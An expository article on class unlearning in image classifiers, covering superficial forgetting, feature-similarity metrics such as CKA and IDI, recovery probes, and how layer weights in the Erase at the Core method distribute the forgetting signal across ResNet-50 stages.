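# Layer-wise loss weighting in representation-level unlearning: should deeper layers carry more of the forgetting signal?

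## Unlearning a class, and checking whether it is gone inside the network

Machine unlearning techniques remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The demand comes partly from laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a photograph from a database does not change a network that trained on it. Developers also want to repair models that learned from corrupted data. Representation-level unlearning has a stricter goal than most work in the field because it tries to remove the chosen material from the network's internal features as well as from its answers.

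Take an image classifier that trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and suppose its owner must make it forget 100 of those classes. The images of the 100 classes are the forget set, and the images of the other 900 are the retain set. The classifier before any unlearning is the original model. Since the forget set consists of whole classes, the task is class unlearning. (Other requests name individual examples scattered across many classes.)

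The surest way to comply is to discard the classifier and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. The retrained model cannot be influenced by the forget set, so researchers use it as the reference for success. Ideally, nobody could tell the unlearned network from the retrained one. This reference has a weakness when the target is a class. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) point out in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that retraining removes the effect of particular examples, which is different from removing a concept. A network that never trained on Rottweilers can still learn a good deal about them from other dogs.

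Retraining is also slow. When Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) tested forgetting five ImageNet-1K classes in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, retraining took 2,662 minutes, or about 44 hours, while twelve approximate methods took between 82 and 794 minutes. Each new deletion request would require retraining again. Approximate methods avoid this by briefly adjusting the original model. For example, gradient ascent raises the network's error on the forget set, and random labelling trains it on forget images with random labels.

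### Stages, parameters and layer weights

A deep network is a chain. ResNet-50, the network in the main ImageNet experiments on layer weights, has four consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Stage 1 turns the image into a large array of activations, stage 2 takes that array as its input and produces another, and so on to stage 4. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is the layer's representation of that input. After stage 4 the network averages its activations over the positions in the image, which leaves 2,048 numbers, $h(x)$. A classifier then gives each class $c$ a score

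$$s_c(x) = v_c \cdot h(x) + b_c,$$

where $v_c$ is a vector belonging to that class and $b_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The classifier is a thin layer on top of a deep structure: it holds about 2 million of ResNet-50's 25 million or so parameters.

Machine-learning writing often calls a network's parameters "weights", which makes them easy to confuse with layer weights. Parameters are the numbers that training changes, including the filters inside each stage and the vectors $v_c$. A researcher sets each layer weight $w_l$ before training, and it multiplies the loss computed at depth $l$. A network with millions of parameters may need only four layer weights. If the loss at stage 2 is 3.0 and its layer weight is 0.4, stage 2 adds 1.2 to the total training loss.

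### Forgetting in the answers but not in the features

Researchers have mostly judged unlearning by the network's outputs. They report its accuracy on the forget set, which should fall to the retrained model's level (zero if that model saw no examples of the class), and its accuracy on the retain set, which should stay high. Many add a membership inference attack, which uses the outputs to guess whether a given image was in the training data.

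A network can pass all of these and still separate the forgotten class from the others in its features. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, call this superficial forgetting. They applied ten unlearning methods to ResNet-50, with 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-1K classes to forget, and scored the methods on outputs and features together. Four of the methods show the range of results. DELETE trains the network to reproduce the original model's output probabilities with the forget classes set to zero. COLA first squeezes the retain classes into tight clusters, in the hope that forget features collapse into them, and then fine-tunes. SCRUB pushes the network away from the original model's outputs on forget data and towards them on retain data. The fourth, random labelling, is described above. In the table, CKA measures how similar the features are to the original model's, on a scale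 from 0 to 100. IDI measures leftover information about the forget set and is 1 for the original model and 0 for the retrained one. Lee and colleagues report its absolute value.

| Network | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | CKA with original | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.98 | 80.01 | 100 | 1.000 |
| DELETE | 1.58 | 80.12 | 97.19 | 0.726 |
| COLA | 0.00 | 72.57 | 89.28 | 0.867 |
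| SCRUB | 1.19 | 67.54 | 52.60 | 0.702 |
| Random labelling | 4.31 | 9.56 | 3.39 | 0.508 |

DELETE's outputs are close to ideal, since the model loses the forget classes and none of its accuracy on the rest, but its features barely change. For a Rottweiler photograph from the forget set, Lee and colleagues found that the five images with the nearest features were the same as in the original model, in a different order. Random labelling changed the features drastically, but it also badly damaged the classifier, so its low CKA is not evidence of successful unlearning.

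Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, had already found the same pattern with 100 random ImageNet classes and ResNet-50. Every unlearned network they tested had features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. The methods also ranked differently when scored on features rather than outputs, so a leaderboard based on outputs could well favour the wrong method.

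Head distillation, a method that Jeon and colleagues designed to be superficial, shows most clearly that output tests such as forget accuracy and membership inference cannot certify that anything has been removed from inside a network. The method freezes the whole network except the final linear layer, then trains that layer to copy the original model's scores with the forget class's score set to minus infinity. On CIFAR-10, a small ten-class image set, this took 6.2 seconds, roughly 30 to 60 times less than competing methods. Forget accuracy fell to zero, and the model's membership inference result was closer to the retrained model's than that of any of the five rival methods. Yet its features were exactly those of the original model, because the layers that produce them were frozen.

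### How the classifier alone can hide a class

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) uses neural collapse to explain why it is so easy to suppress a class without changing its features. Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layer when a classifier trains until its training error is almost zero. Features of images in the same class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, spread as far apart as they can, at equal angles. Each classifier vector $v_c$ aligns with its own class mean $\mu_c$, so choosing the highest score amounts to choosing the nearest class mean.

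Gao and colleagues then ask what happens if the features stay fixed and only the classifier changes, under an objective that raises the loss on forget class $k$ (they call it NegGrad). They prove that the solution has the form

$$v_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad v_i \propto \alpha\,\mu_i + \beta\,\mu_k \ \text{ for every retain class } i,$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The forget class's vector turns around to point directly away from its own features, and the other vectors lean slightly towards them.

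For example, with ten classes and means of length one, the dot product of any two different means is −1/9. Let $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. A forget image sits at $\mu_k$, where its own class now scores −0.5 and each of the nine retain classes scores −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so the network never predicts the forget class for it. An image of retain class $i$ scores about 0.89 for its own class, 0.06 for the forget class and −0.11 for the others, so the network still classifies it correctly. Forget accuracy is therefore zero and retain accuracy is intact, although no feature has changed.

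Because the proof assumes fixed features, it shows that moving the classifier is enough, but not that real methods change only the classifier. To test this, Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the directions of each classifier vector and its class mean, before and after unlearning one CIFAR-10 class. The distance grew for the forget class and hardly changed for the retain classes. They also ran the methods with everything frozen except the classifier. Random labelling then reached 0.00% forget accuracy and 93.39% retain accuracy, compared with 0.00% and 92.93% when it could update the whole network.

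The account fits some methods better than others. After random labelling, assigning each test image to the nearest class mean still identified the "forgotten" CIFAR-10 class 80.25% of the time. After NegGrad+, which adds a loss on retain data to gradient ascent, the figure was 52.00%. Gao and colleagues measured a similar 47.06% on the retrained model, so NegGrad+ evidently changes the features as well.

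### Comparing features: CKA and IDI

Comparing two networks' features number by number is hopeless, because two equally good networks can store the same information in different coordinates. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, gets around this by comparing relations between images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Feed the same $n$ images to both networks, put the features in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per image, and subtract each column's mean. On the 0 to 100 scale, linear CKA is

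$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = 100 \times \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 100 when the two networks arrange the images in the same pattern of similarities. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning representations, gives short proofs that multiplying all features by a constant or rotating them leaves CKA at its maximum. These are changes that random variation in training can produce without altering what the features encode.

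Suppose four images have the features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Tripling every number gives a CKA of 100 with the original features. Deleting the second coordinate instead gives 71. If the last two images had started at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), deleting the second coordinate would still make them indistinguishable from each other, but CKA would stay above 99.9 because that coordinate accounted for very little of the total variance.

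This happens in real networks too. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) cite earlier experiments in which removing low-variance directions barely changed CKA but significantly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the features. They also prove that the opposite error is possible. When part of a set of features is shifted far away in one direction, CKA can fall sharply even though the same linear boundary separates the two parts with the same margin. A single outlying point can be enough. This second error is more worrying for unlearning, because a method could push the whole cluster of forget images to one side and get a low CKA while leaving the class as easy to identify as before.

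A low CKA with the original model is evidence of change, but another measure is needed to show that the change was forgetting. The lowest possible score is also not the target, since the retrained model's own CKA with the original is well above zero.

The Information Difference Index, or IDI, aims more directly at the forgotten material. Give each image a label $B$ that is 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. The mutual information $I(Z_l;B)$ is the amount by which knowing the representation $Z_l$ at layer $l$ reduces uncertainty about that label. Jeon and colleagues add up the differences from the retrained model over the layers and divide by the same sum for the original model:

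$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_l \left[I(Z_l^{\text{unlearned}};B) - I(Z_l^{\text{retrained}};B)\right]}{\sum_l \left[I(Z_l^{\text{original}};B) - I(Z_l^{\text{retrained}};B)\right]}.$$

If the information summed over layers is 0.9 for the original model, 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.6 for the unlearned model, IDI is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so a quarter of the original model's excess over the retrained model remains. If the unlearned model's sum were 0.4, IDI would be −0.25. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning, because the model's features then hold less information about the forget set than those of a model that never trained on it.

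Mutual information in a network can't be measured directly, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it. For layer $l$, they freeze the network up to that layer, reset the later layers to random values and train them to tell forget images from retain images. The best result gives a lower bound on the true value, so a low estimate may partly reflect poor training of those layers. The label $B$ is also coarse. With 100 forget classes, it is 1 for all of them, so information that distinguishes one forget class from another counts only so far as it helps to separate forget images from retain images. Because the formula adds over layers, a surplus at one depth can cancel a deficit at another.

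IDI scores for the same method also differ widely between experiments. Jeon and colleagues reported a score of 0.040 after using their own method, COLA, to unlearn five ImageNet classes. Lee and colleagues measured 0.867 for COLA with 100 classes. Either COLA does not scale or the second set-up suited it poorly, but we cannot tell which from these two numbers alone.

### Recovering the class: probes, prototypes and neighbours

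A linear probe tests whether the forget class can be recovered from the unlearned network's features. A researcher replaces the network's classifier with a new linear one, freezes everything beneath it, trains the new classifier on labelled images that include the forget class, and measures its accuracy on that class. After random labelling on CIFAR-10, the network's own accuracy on the forget class was 0.00%, but Gao and colleagues' probe reached 92.49%, compared with 94.02% for a probe on the original model.

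The same probe scored 77.35% on the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten class, so a high score does not by itself show that unlearning failed. For one forgotten class of CIFAR-100, a hundred-class image set, the probe scored higher on the retrained model (85.20%) than on the original (75.00%). Features that a network learns from some classes are useful for others, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can use them to recognise a class the network never encountered, so the high score partly reflects what the probe itself learned.

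Giving the probe less data helps. Jeon and colleagues retrained the classifier on a random 2% of CIFAR-10 and recovered over 82% accuracy from networks unlearned with random labelling and two other methods, but at most 41% from the retrained model. The gap between those figures is more informative than either one alone. A probe can also miss information that a deeper classifier would recover, because it detects only what a linear boundary can separate.

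Prototype recovery needs fewer examples still. Ha and colleagues average the features of $k$ images from the forgotten class to get a centroid, or prototype,

$$p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i),$$

and assign a new image to the class whose prototype is nearest. Three forget images at (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, −1) have their prototype at (3, 0). A new image at (2.5, 0.5) lies 0.7 from it and 3.5 from another class's prototype at (0, 3), so the rule assigns it to the forgotten class. No training is necessary. Expanding the squared distance shows that the rule is equivalent to writing a new vector $2p$ and a new constant $-\lVert p\rVert^2$ into the classifier's row for the class. In practice Ha and colleagues blend these with the unlearned classifier's values to protect retain accuracy. In terms of neural collapse, the attack turns the reversed vector back towards the features it used to match.

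Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, ran prototype recovery on both unlearned and retrained models, using five real images per forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, it raised DELETE's forget accuracy from zero to 75.94% on average, compared with 10.51% for the retrained model, which is strong evidence that DELETE left the class in place. On CIFAR-100, the gap was smaller (55.00% against 39.60%). Dehghani and colleagues argue that any method using labelled forget images may learn the class from scratch, so that only the excess over a matched retrained model points to leftover structure.

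Using a prototype also assumes that the class forms one compact cluster. If unlearning splits the class into two clumps, the average lands between them and recovery may fail, even though a probe could still find both. Ha and colleagues' own defence scatters the forget features on purpose, and it is not obvious that this erases them.

The last measure, k-NN transfer, tests the features on other image datasets rather than the forget set. Kim and colleagues freeze the unlearned network, compute features for a new dataset and classify each test image by a vote among its $k$ nearest labelled neighbours. With $k = 5$, the value Lee and colleagues use, an image whose neighbours are three finches and two sparrows is classified as a finch. The score is the gap between this accuracy and the retrained model's, and a smaller gap is better.

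When the forget classes are chosen at random, a small gap from the retrained model is weak evidence of forgetting. On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird species, Lee and colleagues' original model scored 43.00% and the retrained model 40.92%, so a model that had forgotten nothing was only 2.08 points from the retrained one. Kim and colleagues explain that similar classes remain in the retain set and supply much the same features. They propose forgetting the classes most similar to the new dataset instead. When Lee and colleagues forgot the 100 ImageNet classes closest to CUB, the retrained model's score fell to 22.82%, and the original model's gap widened to 20.18 points. With random classes, the test is mainly useful for detecting damage; random labelling, for example, left a gap of 33.96 points.

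### From one depth to several

Almost all of these measurements come from the network's deeper layers. Gao and colleagues probe the last layer's features. Lee and colleagues compute CKA and IDI from blocks inside stage 4, so their scores do not directly measure what remains in stages 1 to 3.

The neural-collapse analysis suggests why a loss on the outputs has little effect on the representations at any stage, since reversing one classifier vector can satisfy it. An obvious response is to apply a forgetting loss to the representations at several stages at once, as Lee and colleagues do. This requires deciding how much weight to give the loss at each depth.

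## A forgetting loss at every stage

Erase at the Core (EC), a method from Lee and colleagues, combines two older ideas, deep supervision and contrastive unlearning. Deep supervision trains a network with losses at its intermediate layers as well as at its output. Contrastive unlearning makes a network forget a class by moving the features of forget images towards those of retain images.

Lee and colleagues trace deep supervision to two 2015 papers, on Deeply-Supervised Nets and the image classifier GoogLeNet. Training passes an error signal backwards from a network's output, layer by layer, and the signal can fade before it reaches the early layers. A loss attached to an intermediate layer gives the earlier layers a stronger signal and encourages features that separate the classes. In 2022, Contrastive Deep Supervision put contrastive losses at the intermediate layers to pull the features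 of matching images together and push those of other images apart. EC takes the intermediate losses that these methods used for learning and uses them to make a network forget.

### Auxiliary modules

A loss is easy to compute at stage 4 of ResNet-50 because the network's classifier comes next. The earlier stages have no classifier of their own, so EC attaches an auxiliary module after each of stages 1, 2 and 3. Each module is a small trainable network made of convolution blocks (layers that slide small filters over the array of activations, as the stages themselves do) followed by a linear classifier. There are three blocks after stage 1, two after stage 2 and one after stage 3, so an image passes through a total of four stages and blocks on every route.

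The modules start with random weights, so EC trains them before any unlearning. It freezes the backbone (stages 1 to 4) and the final classifier, then trains the modules' convolution blocks for 80 epochs, or passes through the data, on the full dataset, including the forget classes. The training uses a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the embeddings of images in the same class and pushes different classes apart. An embedding here is the output vector of the last block, scaled to length one. After this step, each module turns its stage's activations into embeddings grouped by class, and the forgetting loss can then break up those groups. The modules' linear classifiers are still random.

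EC then unlearns for 20 epochs, updating the backbone, the final classifier and all the modules together. Afterwards it discards the modules and returns an ordinary ResNet-50.

Preparing the modules takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues trained them for 80 epochs, compared with 182 for the original ResNet-50, although each module epoch takes less computation because the backbone needs no updates. They acknowledge the extra computation but report no running times. The pre-training does not depend on which classes must be forgotten, so a model's owner could do it once, before the first deletion request arrives.

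A more serious worry is that the modules are trainable during unlearning. A final classifier can suppress a class without any change to the features beneath it, and a module has more layers with which to do this. The module attached to stage 1 could lower its forgetting loss by scrambling the forget class within its own blocks while stage 1 barely changes, and EC would then discard those blocks. Lee and colleagues say EC removes knowledge from shallow layers as well as deep ones, but they measured features only at stage 4, so they cannot rule this out.

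### The forgetting loss

EC takes its forgetting loss from Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Unlearning*, the work of a different team. Their method acts on a single embedding, the one that feeds the classifier. They first wrote the loss for sample unlearning, where the forget set is a scattering of individual images. For one forget image with embedding $z$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{a\in N}\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_a/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in P}\exp(z\cdot z_p/\tau)},$$

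where $N$ is the set of retain images from other classes in the batch, $P$ is the set of retain images from the same class, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. The numerator pulls the forget image towards other classes, and the denominator pushes it away from its own.

In class unlearning, $P$ is empty because the whole class is in the forget set. Lee, Zhang and colleagues replace the denominator with $|N|$, the number of retain images in the batch, and describe this as damping that stops the pull from becoming excessive. But the logarithm of a fraction splits into two parts, so the loss becomes

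$$-\frac{z\cdot \bar z_N}{\tau} + \log|N|,$$

where $\bar z_N$ is the average retain embedding. With a fixed batch size, the second part is a constant. It changes the value of the loss but not its gradient, so it cannot damp anything. What is left is a pull with no push, which is hardly contrastive in the usual sense.

EC's version drops the denominator altogether. At depth $l$, with $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set, it is

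$$\mathcal L_{CU}^{\,l} = -\frac{1}{|D_f||D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_f}\sum_{j\in D_r}\log\exp\!\left(\frac{z_i^l\cdot z_j^l}{\tau}\right) = -\frac{\bar z_f^{\,l}\cdot\bar z_r^{\,l}}{\tau}.$$

The logarithm cancels the exponential, and the average over all pairs equals the dot product of the two means. The loss is therefore $-1/\tau$ times the dot product of the mean forget embedding and the mean retain embedding. Its gradient matches that of the earlier class-unlearning loss, except that EC averages over forget images where Lee, Zhang and colleagues sum over them. The EC paper links to no code, so this reading is based on its printed formula and algorithm, which agree.

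The temperature $\tau$ therefore only scales the loss here, whereas in most contrastive losses it controls how much the nearest images count relative to distant ones. Halving $\tau$ has the same effect as doubling the coefficient in front of the loss. EC sets $\tau$ to 0.07, which multiplies the dot product by about 14.3. Lee, Zhang and colleagues used 0.7.

A two-dimensional example shows where the loss moves a forgotten class. Suppose the retain set has two equally large classes, other dogs at (1, 0) and lorries at (0, 1), so its mean embedding is (0.5, 0.5). The forget class is two photographs of Rottweilers, which start at (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), close to the other dogs and far from the lorries. Their mean is (0.7, −0.7), so the dot product of the two means is 0.35 − 0.35 = 0, and the loss is also 0. If both Rottweilers move onto the other dogs at (1, 0), the dot product is 0.5 and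 the loss falls to −7.1. If they move to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between dogs and lorries, the dot product is 0.71 and the loss falls further, to −10.1.

This matches the aim Lee, Zhang and colleagues described in a first version from January 2024, which was for forget embeddings to end up in the middle of all the retain samples. But retraining doesn't do this. *CoUn* (Khalil, Setayesh and Li, 2025) starts from the observation that a retrained model classifies forget images by their similarity in meaning to the retain data. A retrained model would put the Rottweilers among the other dogs, where EC's loss is higher than at the halfway point.

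Real networks need not reach this extreme. After applying EC, Lee and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of one Rottweiler photograph. The closest was another Rottweiler and the second was a Labrador retriever, as in the retrained model. In the original model, the second was a black-and-tan coonhound. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one photograph.

### Keeping the retain classes apart

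The forgetting loss reaches its minimum of about −14.3 when every image, forget or retain, has the same embedding, a solution that is easy to reach but useless. Even before that point, the loss pulls forget and retain images towards each other, so the retain images drift too. Lee, Zhang and colleagues point out that this drift lowers accuracy and weakens the forgetting, so they add a cross-entropy loss on the retain images. This is the standard loss for training classifiers, and it penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability.

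EC does this at all four depths. At stages 1 to 3 the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal L_{CE}^{\,l}$, uses the module's linear classifier, and at stage 4 it uses the network's own. The total is

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{l=1}^{4} w_l\left(\lambda_{CU}\,\mathcal L_{CU}^{\,l} + \lambda_{CE}\,\mathcal L_{CE}^{\,l}\right),$$

with layer weights $w = (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0)$ and $\lambda_{CU} = \lambda_{CE} = 1.5$. The two $\lambda$ coefficients set the balance between forgetting and retaining. Suppose that at some point in training every stage has a forgetting loss of −5 and a cross-entropy loss of 2. Each stage then has a combined loss of 1.5 × (−3) = −4.5 before weighting. Stage 1 adds −0.9 to the total and stage 4 adds −4.5.

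Each layer weight multiplies both losses at its stage, so raising $w_1$ strengthens forgetting at stage 1 and the pressure to keep the retain classes separable there by the same factor. The weights therefore control how much each stage counts relative to the others, not the balance between forgetting and retention within a stage. With EC's values, stage 4 has 42% of the total weight and stage 1 has 8%. Lee and colleagues weight deeper layers more because, they say, those layers hold the features that best distinguish classes. They also tried equal and reversed weights.

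### Results against contrastive unlearning

Contrastive unlearning on one embedding is the natural comparison for EC, which extends it to four depths. Lee, Zhang and colleagues evaluated it on class unlearning by accuracy and running time. With one CIFAR-10 class and ResNet-18, it reduced forget accuracy to zero in 49 seconds, while retraining took 1,566 seconds. Test accuracy on the other classes was 85.79%, compared with 86.96% for retraining. They stop training once accuracy on the forget class falls to the level of a random guess, so the stopping rule depends on the model's outputs even though the method works on its features.

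Lee and colleagues ran both methods for 20 epochs and also measured the features. The table covers four settings and reports the absolute value of IDI. In the second setting, the forget set is the 100 ImageNet classes closest to the bird dataset CUB. The last setting uses Swin-Tiny, a transformer, which is a different kind of image network but also has four stages. In every setting, both methods left at most 0.02% accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes.

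| Setting | Model | Test retain accuracy (%) | CKA with original | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, 100 random classes | Retrained | 77.62 | 86.19 | 0.000 |
| | Contrastive unlearning | 75.49 | 69.52 | 0.403 |
| | EC | 73.84 | 38.68 | 0.051 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, 100 bird-like classes | Retrained | 74.27 | 78.65 | 0.000 |
| | Contrastive unlearning | 73.49 | 84.69 | 0.311 |
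| | EC | 72.14 | 77.89 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 10 random classes | Retrained | 75.88 | 72.59 | 0.000 |
| | Contrastive unlearning | 76.22 | 66.93 | 0.539 |
| | EC | 74.80 | 61.98 | 0.291 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-Tiny, 100 random classes | Retrained | 79.85 | 89.29 | 0.000 |
| | Contrastive unlearning | 76.23 | 85.07 | 1.451 |
| | EC | 76.67 | 78.24 | 0.477 |

The best evidence for EC is that it has the lower IDI in every setting and almost matches the retrained model in the first. However, it lowers test accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points in the ResNet-50 settings.

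The CKA results are less convincing. Lee and colleagues treat a lower score as better, and EC's 38.68 is by far the lowest among the methods that leave the classifier usable, but the retrained model scores 86.19. EC's features are therefore much further from the original model's than those of a network that never saw the forget classes. Contrastive unlearning's score is closer to the retrained model's. If the goal is to resemble the retrained model, EC changes the features too much in this setting. Its CKA nearly matches the retrained model's only with the bird-like classes.

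The bird-like classes also produced EC's worst result. After EC was used to erase the 100 most bird-like classes, the network's features were better at telling bird species apart than before. In Lee and colleagues' k-NN transfer test on CUB, EC scored 45.46%, compared with 43.00% for the original model and 22.82% for the retrained model. Contrastive unlearning did slightly worse than EC, at 46.73%, while SCRUB came close to the retrained model, at 23.54%.

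The form of the loss may explain this result. It pulls all forget embeddings towards one place but does not directly separate a forgotten species from its usual neighbours. A cluster can move and shrink while every image in it keeps the same nearest neighbours. IDI would not detect this because it treats all the forget classes as one group. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that EC erases the classes at the core.

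The Swin-Tiny result is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee and colleagues applied cross-entropy only at this network's final classifier, so this experiment tests a different version of EC. They also started both the original and the retrained Swin-Tiny from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that includes the ImageNet-1K classes. The "retrained" model had therefore very probably been trained on the forget classes, which makes it a poor reference for a model never trained on them. EC's lead in IDI is also smaller against other unlearning methods, such as pseudo-labelling, which scored 0.522 to EC's 0.477 and had slightly higher test retain accuracy.

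None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using several depths. EC ran with both $\lambda$ coefficients at 1.5 and contrastive unlearning with both at 1.0, so even the stage-4 part of EC's loss had 1.5 times the weight. Lee and colleagues tuned each method separately, which is fair for judging which method works better. But they did not run EC on stage 4 alone with the same coefficients, which would help show what the extra depths contribute.

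### Which parts of EC matter

Lee and colleagues removed or added other components one at a time, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with 100 randomly chosen forget classes. Forget accuracy was zero in every case.

| Version | Retain accuracy (%) | Test retain accuracy (%) | CKA with original | IDI (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 72.63 | 73.84 | 38.68 | 0.051 |
| Cross-entropy at the final classifier only | 74.66 | 74.40 | 59.28 | 0.205 |
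| No auxiliary modules | 71.37 | 73.48 | 63.07 | 0.233 |
| Extra losses inside stage 4 | 73.48 | 74.54 | 56.03 | 0.100 |

Without cross-entropy at stages 1 to 3, forgetting was clearly weaker, even though cross-entropy is there to preserve the retain classes. The likely reason is the useless solution described above. A module with only a forgetting loss can send every image to one point, after which its loss can't fall any further and the backbone gets no more signal from it. Having to classify retain images as well prevents this. Lee and colleagues conclude that the intermediate cross-entropy losses also help accuracy, but in their own results retain accuracy was two points higher without them.

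When Lee and colleagues removed the modules, the raw IDI was −0.233, which means over-unlearning. They read this as a sign that the modules prevent excessive change to the features. It also fits the worry that the modules absorb part of the forgetting themselves, since the backbone lost more information without them. CKA complicates both readings because, at 63.07, the features without modules were closer to the original model's than EC's were, so by that measure they had changed less.

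In the last version, Lee and colleagues added losses after the first two of the three blocks in stage 4 of ResNet-50, on top of the four losses that EC already has. More of the training signal then came from the deepest stage, yet forgetting got weaker and accuracy rose a little. They suggest that overlapping losses within one stage limit how much it can reorganise its features. They don't say what layer weights the extra losses had, so it is unclear how much the balance between stages shifted. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more supervision at depth always means more forgetting.

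Lee and colleagues also added EC's multi-stage losses to two other methods. DUCK, which moves forget features towards the centres of other classes, improved from 0.538 to 0.511 on IDI and from 90.15 to 87.67 on CKA, and gained 0.66 points of test retain accuracy. COLA improved from 0.867 to 0.846 on IDI and from 89.28 to 89.15 on CKA, with accuracy almost unchanged. The researchers give one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs, so COLA's gains could easily be noise. Going from contrastive unlearning to EC cut IDI by 0.352, more than ten times the reduction for either DUCK or COLA. Supervision at several depths evidently does not produce gains that large by itself. Much of EC's advantage probably comes from how that supervision combines with EC's particular forgetting loss, or from the larger coefficients.

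## What a layer weight does to each stage's update

EC's layer weights multiply losses, but forgetting happens when training changes the stages' parameters. Weighting a stage's loss differs from weighting its update, because the loss also changes any earlier stages. The loss at stage 4 depends on what stages 1 to 3 compute, so it changes all four stages, while the loss at stage 1 changes only stage 1 and its auxiliary module.

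### Which losses reach which stage

Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters of stage $k$, $f_k$ the activations it produces, and $\ell_l$ the combined forgetting and cross-entropy loss at depth $l$ before weighting. The total loss is $\sum_l w_l\ell_l$, where $w_l$ is the weight on depth $l$. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of this total.

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. For stage $k$, the losses at earlier depths drop out, because changing stage 3 cannot alter what stages 1 and 2 have already produced. What remains is

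$$g_k = \sum_{l=k}^{4} w_l\, g_{k,l}, \qquad g_{k,l} = \frac{\partial \ell_l}{\partial f_l}\,\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial f_{l-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial f_{k+1}}{\partial f_k}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

The middle factors are Jacobians, matrices that measure how each output of a stage changes with each of its inputs. With EC's weights, stage 2 receives $0.4\,g_{2,2} + 0.8\,g_{2,3} + 1.0\,g_{2,4}$.

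Early-exit networks have the same structure, with classifiers at several depths so that they can answer easy inputs without running every layer. *Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives this weighted sum for such networks, and *Deep Feature Surgery* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes out the Jacobians. Both papers cover learning classes rather than forgetting them, but the algebra does not depend on what the losses are for.

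Suppose for now that every loss sends a gradient of the same size and direction to each stage it reaches. The update to stage $k$ is then proportional to the sum of the layer weights from $k$ to 4. The table gives this sum for the five sets of layer weights that Lee and colleagues tried.

| Layer weights | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
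| Uniform (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Inverted (1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Steeper rising (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Last two only (0, 0, 1.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The settings differ least at stage 1 and most at stage 4, where the total is five times as large with rising weights as with inverted ones. Even rising weights give stage 1 the largest total, 2.4 times that of stage 4. No set of positive layer weights can reverse this order, since each stage receives everything the next stage receives plus the weight of its own loss. Rising weights only make the totals more even. Putting all the weight on the last loss would make them equal, but that is ordinary unlearning with a loss at the end of the network.

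Rising and inverted weights give stage 1 the same total weight. With rising weights, the final loss contributes five times as much to that total as stage 1's own loss, and with inverted weights, stage 1's own loss contributes five times as much as the final loss. The choice between them therefore mainly affects how much each loss contributes to stage 1's update. Stage 4 receives only one loss, so the choice affects only the size of its update.

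### When the gradients are unequal or conflict

Real gradients change size as they pass back through the Jacobians. If each stage halves the gradient, stage 1 receives 0.73 with rising weights and 1.53 with inverted ones. If each stage doubles it, the figures are 12.2 and 5.8. Which weighting gives stage 1 the larger gradient therefore depends on the network.

ResNet-50 has residual connections, which limit the fading. A residual block adds its input $x$ to a computed correction $r(x)$, so the Jacobian of this sum is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of $r$. The gradient still gets through even if the Jacobian of $r$ is close to zero. But the first block of each stage changes the shape of the array, so its shortcut is a trained filter rather than a plain copy, and this filter can shrink or enlarge the gradient. Older networks had no such shortcuts. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks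 with Deep Supervision*, a 2015 paper, describes running an eight-layer network for 10 to 50 iterations, plotting the average gradient at each layer, and using the plot to choose where to attach an extra loss (after the fourth layer).

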